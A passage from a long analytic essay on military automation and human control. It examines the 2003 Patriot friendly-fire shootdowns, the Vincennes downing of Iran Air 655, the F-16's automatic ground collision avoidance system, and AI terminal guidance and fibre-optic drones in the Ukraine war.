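After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode rather than returning it to semi-automatic, and put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile. A press account in the AI Incident Database describes how their reports made people at both batteries and the command centre increasingly confident that the missile was real. According to Hawley, there was no missile and radar interference had produced a false track. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report was not independent evidence and should have added little confidence.

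The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes he meant only to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

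The official summary differs from Hawley's account in treating the jet itself as the object that the batteries mistook for a missile. It does not explain the mistake, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* points out. Hawley's account does offer a cause, which is that the track on the operators' screens was of something else, so they never had a chance to identify the jet.

In either version, a measure meant to restore human control worked only if everyone knew which mode the system was in. Predator crews had made similar mistakes about their autopilot. Semi-automatic mode would have required a separate order to fire, which might have given the director time to realise the track was false. But he might have given the order anyway, since several people by then believed the missile was real.

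An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded by barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, so this is a clear exception to the prediction that functions do not return to people. The drawback is that there is often no time to ask the Air Force for permission to fire at a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came during that campaign, so the stricter rule was never tested in the situation for which the Army had wanted automatic firing.

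### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and there were about 60 Patriot units on the ground.

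With so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles, even a very accurate system can be dangerous. Suppose Patriot mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, less than half a per cent would be wrong. A crew could then reasonably trust every alarm, and hesitation would be the greater danger.

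The actual result was two wrong engagements out of 11, or about one for every 20,000 flights. The per-flight figure is not a true error rate, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The result does support the Defense Science Board's main criticism of Patriot, that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to make it possible.

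The task force gave equal attention to two problems outside Patriot. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The different air defence systems also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Giving the operators more control would have achieved little unless they also had better information.

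### Supervision by veto

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to a study by Hawley's laboratory. Hawley concluded that the Army had changed the operators' job without preparing them for the new one. Instead of controlling engagements themselves, they now monitored a computer and could intervene if it went wrong. But their training still consisted largely of rote drills, and its main purpose was to certify them for the crew rota.

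A supervisor with a veto must notice the problem, have some reason to doubt the machine and time to act, and be willing to accept the consequences if the machine was right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were alert and had a minute to act, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check, and wrongly stopping it might have killed them. The tactical director in the F/A-18 incident did not realise that his order would start an engagement he might have to stop.

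Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Officials could still claim that a human was in control, even if that human was little more than "a warm body" at the console. Autonomy can so creep upward without any change in the crew's formal powers.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight of firing decisions. Trainees practised situations like the two shootdowns and learned how to query the computer's classifications. But the Army did not substantially lengthen their training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

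He argues both that the crews were poorly trained and that people are bad at monitoring, and these claims lead to different remedies. If poor training was the main problem, longer training with difficult cases should make the veto work. But if people are simply bad at monitoring, the veto will often fail even with excellent training. The errors in later tests are consistent with both claims, because the Army never tried the much longer training he wanted.

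Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when the system deserves trust and when it needs closer checking. They would have to judge each situation instead of following a general rule. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot. He accepts that they could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that supervisors who trust the automation too little can also cause a disaster.

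### The Vincennes and the computer that was right

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to Singer, the computer displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew had data showing otherwise, but they trusted the computer more, and none of the 18 people on the command team would challenge it.

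The Navy's investigation reached almost the opposite conclusion. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with tapes that recorded the ship's Aegis data and many of the crew's button presses second by second. The tapes contradicted what the crew had reported during the engagement and what they remembered afterwards:

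| | Crew's reports | Aegis data |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | F-14 sending a military IFF code | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude just before firing | Descending, at about 7,800 feet | Climbing, at more than 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots and increasing | About 380 knots |

The misidentification began with the crew. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after takeoff, following standing orders for flights from Iran. The identification supervisor then selected it on his console to read its IFF code. His equipment picked up replies only from a particular area, which did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds and, in that time, saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, but he announced a possible F-14.

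Another operator added the label "F-14" to the track on the large display. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on the air picture, queried the aircraft again and received only the civilian type of code. Military aircraft could also send such codes, so this did not rule out a fighter. The airliner was also late, and its pilot did not answer repeated radio warnings, some of which were sent on a military frequency. The pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

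One officer did challenge the identification, jumping up to tell the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. He told his superior that he intended to engage and asked for his agreement, although Singer also writes that the ship had authority to fire without asking more senior officers. The superior agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data to check the identification.

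Altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, when the coordinator began to report that it was descending. Fogarty suggests that he may have confused range with altitude, or passed on ranges that others took for altitudes. Medical experts offered a broader explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Rogers's main adviser on air threats did not check the altitude on the console in front of him. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had relied on colleagues he trusted.

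Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he turned the firing key, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment across the control room.

The crew of the Vincennes had far more than a veto, because several people had to complete a sequence of commands before the ship could fire. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar beam for guiding the missiles, but the system rejected the requests because a colleague had not finished the authorisation. That colleague kept pressing "engage" without first selecting a weapon. The crew kept trying to launch, and the computer blocked them until they completed the steps correctly.

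The Navy's conclusion calls for some caution, since the Navy had an interest in protecting the reputation of an expensive new system. But the crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing and received a civilian type of code. Its captain, who was not in a gunfight at the time, judged that the aircraft was no threat.

The belief that the computer was wrong is understandable. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* recounts that soon after the incident Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that Aegis had tracked a fast aircraft descending toward the ship. Some critics of Aegis suspected a malfunction until the investigation became public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*.

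Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that correct information would have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been flying toward the ship without answering. Even on Crowe's view, deference to a computer was not the reason the crew fired.

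The Vincennes is therefore poor evidence for automation bias. The closest example is the supervisor's belief that the code on his screen belonged to the aircraft he had selected, but in that case the system did less automatically than he assumed. Singer's claim that engineers had designed Aegis for battles in the open ocean is better supported. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft had the same limitation, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

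The displays also made it easier for the crew to make mistakes. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he relied on others to read it from their consoles and call it out. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would have given the computer slightly more of the work and helped Rogers make a better decision himself.

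Better links between sensors and displays create a different weakness, because crews may not notice when a link fails. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link for sharing aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The jets appeared as "unknown", and people on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators cited a false belief that the data link and IFF were working properly. They still held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

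## The F-16 system that takes control to avoid hitting the ground

The Army had Patriot crews watch a computer and stop it when it went wrong. With the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, the pilot flies while the computer monitors the aircraft and takes over only if it is about to hit the ground. The computer doesn't need the pilot's approval to do this. That gives it a great deal of authority, but seems to have reduced pilots' awareness of their aircraft only a little.

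### Crashes in working aircraft

Controlled flight into terrain means that a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot avoid it in time. Fighter pilots can faint from the forces of a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they stop checking their height. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which these crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses but 75 per cent of F-16 pilots' deaths. The share of deaths is probably higher because a pilot with a failed engine often has time to eject, while one who does not know the ground is near has no reason to.

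Engineers first tried to prevent ground collisions by warning pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that warning systems greatly reduced these accidents in aviation as a whole but then reached their limits. Needless alarms led pilots to switch the systems off. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. A study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that their rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

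### How the recovery works

Auto GCAS repeats a short calculation throughout the flight:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency pull-up.
3. It uses the map to work out the profile of the nearby ground, given the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
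5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

The height at which the system takes control depends on the dive, because an aircraft diving steeply needs far more room to pull up than one descending gently. In two incidents in 2020, it took over at about 2,600 feet and 4,000 feet, according to Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*. Two chevrons on the display in front of the windscreen move together as a recovery approaches, so the pilot can see it coming.

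### Why it acts so late

The engineers' first design priority was to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, their second was not to interfere with the mission, and their third was to prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. This order makes sense for pilots who often fly close to the ground deliberately, since an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack. Pilots can also turn Auto GCAS off. A slightly earlier recovery would be safer on any one dive, but more pilots could die overall if it led them to stop using the system.

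In 1997 the engineers ran flight tests to find out how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots to accept it. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. According to Niedober and colleagues, the resulting rule is that pilots accept a recovery if it is aggressive and starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. At 450 knots, an F-16 covers about 350 metres in that time, and the total allowance for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction has to fit within that distance.

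The rule also shows why a better warning would not have been enough. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, but pilots find a warning that leaves two seconds too early to accept. One that leaves 1.5 seconds comes too late for them to use. A computer can begin the recovery without that reaction time. This measured half-second gap is a much more specific reason for automation than the Pentagon's general aim of reducing human control.

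Late activation also leaves an alert pilot free to act first. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. The system therefore serves as a backup to the pilot's own recovery.

### The pilot's override

A pilot can override Auto GCAS or turn it off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes two settings. The "norm" mode has safety margins that suit most flying, while the "min" mode shrinks them to avoid unwanted recoveries at low level, which reduces protection. The off switch was an important reason test pilots trusted the system. According to Edwards Air Force Base, pilots in one training squadron had to check before flying that the system was on.

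An F-16 pilot's override guards against an unnecessary pull-up, which the late trigger already makes unlikely. The system still works as intended if the pilot is unconscious and cannot use the override. By contrast, the Army relied on a Patriot crew's veto to catch the computer's mistakes.

### Thirty years from first tests to service

Engineers began developing Auto GCAS in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The first version worked only in limited conditions and relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground but cannot detect a mountain ahead. A digital map replaced the altimeter between 1990 and 1992. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* attributes the early delay to 1980s data storage, which was too limited for ordinary fighters to carry the system.

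Storage explains only part of the delay. Until 1997 the programme treated Auto GCAS as a support system for other tests rather than a main subject of research. By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for it, so the team looked for partners abroad, and Sweden joined. In 1998 the partners tested a version covering the F-16's full range of flight conditions, but the Air Force did not put the system into service for another 16 years.

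Pressure from outside the programme finally moved Auto GCAS forward. In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. Air Combat Command reports that the 2005–06 study concluded fighters could meet this goal only with Auto GCAS, and that its author estimated each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft. NLR believes that these savings, more than the lives saved, persuaded the Pentagon. By autumn 2010 testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014.

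This history fits the prediction that each step has a local reason, and in this case officials wrote the reason down before the change. It fits less well with the idea that each step makes the next easier. Earlier automation did supply necessary equipment, because the first F-16s to get Auto GCAS were those with digital flight control computers. But a working system went unused for years until someone had to meet a target for reducing accidents.

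### The save record and its limits

One of the first saves came during a steep strafing attack, when the system pulled the aircraft up "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 2016 a foreign student pilot fainted during a training fight. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he recalled "just waking up and hearing 'recover.'" By then the system had four saves. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the official count in April 2022 was 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and that disorientation was the most common cause.

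The figure for the F-16 has hardly changed since. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, said it had saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)). Either the system has had few or no further saves in the F-16, or the company has not updated its number.

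Counting saves also takes some judgement, because someone has to decide what would have happened without the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In the two F-16 incidents of 2020, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it. One of them might have woken in time anyway.

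The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system, Auto GCAS, can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. That figure comes from applying the design to past accidents, not from its service record. A success rate in service would have to count crashes of equipped aircraft as well as saves. Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, and it protects less in the "min" mode, which pilots use when already close to the ground.

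### Pilots' trust before and after fielding

Before the system entered service, Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had tested it and asked whether they trusted it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) reports that the pilots cared most that it did not take over unnecessarily. They also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and a manoeuvre that matched what pilots learn to do themselves.

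In the companion study, Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers for the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Four fifths of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts first and reports afterwards, as did about two thirds of the test pilots. This is striking because fighter pilots have a reputation for wanting to stay in control. However, both groups knew the system unusually well, and the researchers warned that ordinary pilots might resist it. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of both studies, had also worked on the system's terrain maps.

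A later survey covered 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, about 12 per cent of whom had experienced an activation. Their trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about it and the situation they were in. Most had never been rescued by the system, so their trust had to rest on training, other pilots' stories and many flights on which it did nothing. For a pilot worried about interference, those flights are good evidence that the system won't interfere.

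Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and his colleagues feared that pilots who expected Auto GCAS to save them might fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did before. If they took more risks, the system would still save some of them, but it would improve safety less.

### How trust changed in an autonomous aircraft

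Auto GCAS acts too rarely to provide much evidence about trust in a machine that flies all the time. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. It flew about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. Two pilots and three engineers later reviewed videos and flight data to estimate how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it alone. In the paper's model, the pilot takes over when trust falls below the amount needed.

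| Phase | What happened to trust | How much trust the crew needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Fairly steady | Very little, though impatient pilots sometimes took over because the computer drove slowly |
| Takeoff | Fell if the nose dipped suddenly after lift-off, even when this was safe | Rose with speed, then fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a failure |
| Cruise | Grew slowly as the computer kept flying more smoothly and precisely than the pilot | Fairly steady |
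| Landing | Returned to its taxi level once off the runway | The most of any phase |

During takeoff and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnected the autopilot. In some tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the computer was, although they knew the computer had finer control.

This complicates the idea that success with one function leads people to hand over another. Good performance in cruise built trust, but pilots still guarded the controls during landing, which required more trust. The evidence is thin because it relies on five people's later recollections of how they felt, and most of the paper's authors worked for Ribbit, which developed the system. Pilots might also have stopped keeping a hand near the switch after another thousand landings.

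### Arguments for further automation

Supporters have used the success of Auto GCAS to argue for more automation, most directly for putting the same function on other aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019. The US Navy's Super Hornets had a system that only gave warnings and guidance, and a House provision in the defence bill for fiscal year 2019 called for an automatic one. In Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*, the programme manager said installation would be easy but trials might cost a lot, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Navy was only about to begin installation in 2026, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

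A national commission on military aviation safety cited Auto GCAS when it recommended additional systems to avoid other aircraft and recover from disorientation, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The laboratory had already developed a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions, but a gap in the data link between aircraft delayed it.

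A more ambitious proposal is to use Auto GCAS as a model for supervising computers. A simple, well-tested system would monitor a more complicated controller and intervene only when safety requires it, a method engineers call run time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers such as neural networks, although Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to a test F-16, which could make AI-flown fighters easier to approve.

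That would be a much larger transfer of control than the original one. On an ordinary F-16, the safety system backs up a person who is still flying. With an AI controller, it would help to justify removing that person from the controls. It would guard against only the dangers its designers had defined, such as flying into a mountain, and would not prevent the aircraft from following the wrong lorry.

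### Why pilots lose little awareness

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot to fly, plan and decide between emergencies, so the pilot never falls into the passive monitoring that erodes awareness under continuous automation. Manual skill should not fade either, because the pilot keeps practising it. The system takes control for seconds and returns the aircraft upright and clear of the ground, when taking over is about as easy as it can be. In many of these emergencies the pilot had already lost awareness, so the system's intervention could do little to reduce it further.

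The narrow trigger also helps. The computer only has to work out whether the aircraft can still miss the ground, not whether the pilot has fainted, is confused or is staring at a target. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* considers systems that would judge the pilot's mental state, and warns that a system that abruptly took control because it inferred overload could surprise pilots and make them less willing to rely on it. Such a system might also take over when the pilot was coping well, which Auto GCAS has little opportunity to do in the last 1.5 seconds.

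These reasons come from the system's design and from simulator experiments on other kinds of automation. A direct test would compare how closely pilots watch their height with the system on and off. If they paid less attention with it on, they would have lost some awareness and would be in more danger than before if they then flew an aircraft without Auto GCAS.

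## Drones in Ukraine: autonomy as an answer to jamming

Russian jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link to a Ukrainian attack drone in the last stretch of its flight, so on some drones a computer takes control at that point and keeps it until the drone explodes. Auto GCAS, by comparison, returns control of an F-16 to the pilot after a few seconds. Singer predicted that militaries would want a backup plan for broken links, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested that prediction. The war has also produced an alternative, a drone that trails an optical cable, which defeats jamming and leaves the pilot in control.

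### From rare fault to normal condition

A remotely flown drone needs a two-way link to carry the pilot's commands to the aircraft and return the video the pilot uses to choose the next command. A Predator on autopilot could fly without either for some time. If the signal failed, it followed a lost-link route its crew had programmed in advance, typically circling while the crew tried to reconnect and then heading for its base. A Global Hawk could also land by itself. Many small camera drones hover, land or return to where they took off when they lose the link. These responses protect the aircraft and, if it is armed, end the attack.

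They are little help to a first-person-view (FPV) drone, the small explosive-carrying quadcopter that both armies use in huge numbers. Its pilot wears video goggles and steers by hand for the whole flight, so its neglect time is close to zero. If the link fails, the drone usually crashes. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment from drones on their final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends, and Ukraine's jammers sometimes cut off its own drones.

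Skydio, a US manufacturer, built its X2 drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. In Ukraine, Russian jamming broke the X2's communications, as Skydio's team had warned it would, and the failure damaged the company's reputation. A drone that flew home whenever it lost its link would survive but rarely hit a defended target.

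### What the computer took over

Jamming also blocks or falsifies the satellite signals that drones use to find their position. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones can instead find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press. This replaces a satellite signal rather than a human decision, but it lets a drone continue when its crew cannot tell where it is.

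With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it, and the computer then steers the drone toward it. As with automatic landing on the Reaper, an onboard computer makes the quick corrections near the ground instead of a distant pilot. Russia uses similar systems. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose developers say it can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

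Long-range drones divide the work in almost the reverse way. The Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route alone, but a person mainly controls its final approach. CSIS reports that such drones have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators stay in contact near the target. If the link is better there than at the border, the computer flies the part of the route where the crew cannot. Much of the automation in these drones went where the link was weakest, rather than spreading steadily from simple tasks to difficult ones.

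Planning has grown as well. One Lyutyi operator receives a 15-to-20-page document setting out the mission minute by minute, and does not know who wrote it. As with the Global Hawk, people exercise much of their control before takeoff.

### When the decision becomes final

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border where Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, then tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They checked the building against a map, agreed it was the target, and handed control to the computer. The link failed during the descent, but the Bumblebee continued and hit the wall.

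Lipa and Bober were in the loop when they chose the building, on the loop while they still had a signal, and out of the loop once they lost it, at a moment they did not choose. A pilot can still intervene if the link holds. In a test that the newspaper watched, a pilot twice steered a drone away from a car at the last moment. Under jamming, the handover may be the pilot's last chance to call off the attack.

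The point of no return has also moved earlier. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module that could at first take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 could do so from 2,000 metres. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover 400 metres in 24 seconds and 2,000 metres in two minutes. In that time, a soldier could surrender or a civilian could walk into a targeted building. The pilot still approves every target, but the approval has to remain right for five times as long. Autonomy has therefore increased without any change in the formal rules. The 2,000-metre range may not be typical, however. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a report that Ukrainian drones use machine vision for the last several hundred metres.

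Once the video is gone, the operator has only what they knew at the handover and could predict from it. They cannot tell whether the computer is still following the right vehicle or has switched to another. They also have no way to take over, so better training in doing so would not help. It would help to choose the target more carefully, hand over later, or watch through a second drone. Another drone filmed the strike at Borysivka, but even then it was unclear whether anyone had been hurt.

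How much human control terminal guidance removes depends on the alternative. If a drone's link would have worked until impact, the operator loses the chance to reconsider. But an artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and the pilot of a jammed FPV drone can neither recall it nor see through its camera, so it may come down anywhere. Terminal guidance may make the explosive more likely to reach the place a person chose than in either of those cases.

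### How many drones have guidance

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025, the company NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules, according to The New York Times. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian companies were by then producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year. NORDA's modules were therefore enough for about one in 90 of a year's drones. Other companies also sold guidance, so the full share was higher, but drones under complete human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

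Trench Art reports that terminal guidance has since spread, reaching FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range attack drones in 2026. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

Manufacturers' claims go further than the documented cases. In a pamphlet, the Bumblebee's maker counted more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure does not show how many drones hit their targets. Companies also say that their systems can strike moving vehicles. The newspaper saw NORDA's software repeatedly chase a car, but in daylight, on open farmland and with no other traffic. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

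### How often they hit

The best-known hit rates come from interviews, not from published counts of flights. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* includes a separate estimate that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024.

| Type of control | Reported success rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
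| Manual, most small FPV missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Manual, in 2024 | 30–50% | Unnamed official, via GZERO Media |
| Manual, general estimate | 10–20% | Soldiers and companies, to CSIS |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Soldiers and companies, to CSIS |

CSIS concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. That is right if the success rate under manual control is 20 per cent, but for a highly skilled pilot the improvement is between 1.4 and 2.7 times on the same figures. CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This may not be independent evidence, because a success rate of about 12 per cent would mean eight or nine attempts per hit.

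The success rate also depends on whether it is counted from launch or from handover, when the pilot marks a target and the guidance takes over, and CSIS does not say which it means. In an invented example, a unit launches 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 45 hit. The success rate is then 75 per cent of handovers but only 45 per cent of launches. Units with guided drones may also have better pilots or choose easier targets, and a "hit" includes landing within a reasonable distance of the aim point. Some of the people who supplied the estimates sell the technology.

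Autonomous guidance plausibly helps a lot under jamming, since a jammed drone without it often crashes. It is less clear that the computer flies better than a good pilot with a working link. Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that autonomous weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. Guidance probably helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or the signal is poor.

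### Interceptors

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shahed-type drones, which fly long distances and explode on impact. Ukraine increasingly sends cheap interceptor drones to destroy them. People pilot most of these interceptors with direction from radar crews, but some use terminal guidance for the final approach.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, describes a more autonomous interceptor called Octopus. Its designers intended it to find and destroy incoming drones under preset rules, without a person approving each one. Its supervisors are therefore on the loop, an arrangement that US policy also allows for defence against attacks too fast for individual approval. The article explains how Octopus should work but does not report that it has been used. A Ukrainian interviewee whose brigade uses 14 interceptors told Molloy that manufacturers were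 all working on full autonomy but "they are not there yet".

Automation also appears to play a small part in interception. A New York Times report reposted on a blog by JL (2026) counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that interceptors had stopped 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026 alone, according to ThePrint. The second figure includes much easier targets than Shaheds, and nobody outside the ministry appears to have checked it. Even if it were ten times too high, pilots would still have made the great majority of the interceptions.

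### The cable as an alternative

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so radio jamming cannot interrupt them, and the pilot can see the target and change course until impact. The drone can also enter buildings and basements, where a radio link would fail.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024, and Ukraine copied them within about a week, according to Molloy. A Ukrainian manufacturer told her that his company had built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Fibre-optic control became common only after factories began making much more cable in 2024 and 2025. The price of cable therefore helped determine whether a human pilot could keep control during the final approach.

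Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones had risen from about 20 to 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, without giving a source. The National Guard may not be typical, but fibre is a major answer to jamming on either set of figures.

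This is strong evidence that jamming does not make autonomy inevitable, but weaker evidence that functions return from computers to people. Many of the new fibre-optic drones probably replaced ordinary radio-controlled ones, so their pilots kept a function that a computer might otherwise have taken over.

Fibre-optic cable adds weight and can catch on trees, so drones in woodland have to fly slowly, and soldiers have shot some down with shotguns. In January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, which kept launch crews fairly close to the front. Cable can replace autonomy as an answer to jamming, but each drone still needs a pilot's full attention, so an army short of pilots has a reason to automate.

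### Arguments for and against more autonomy

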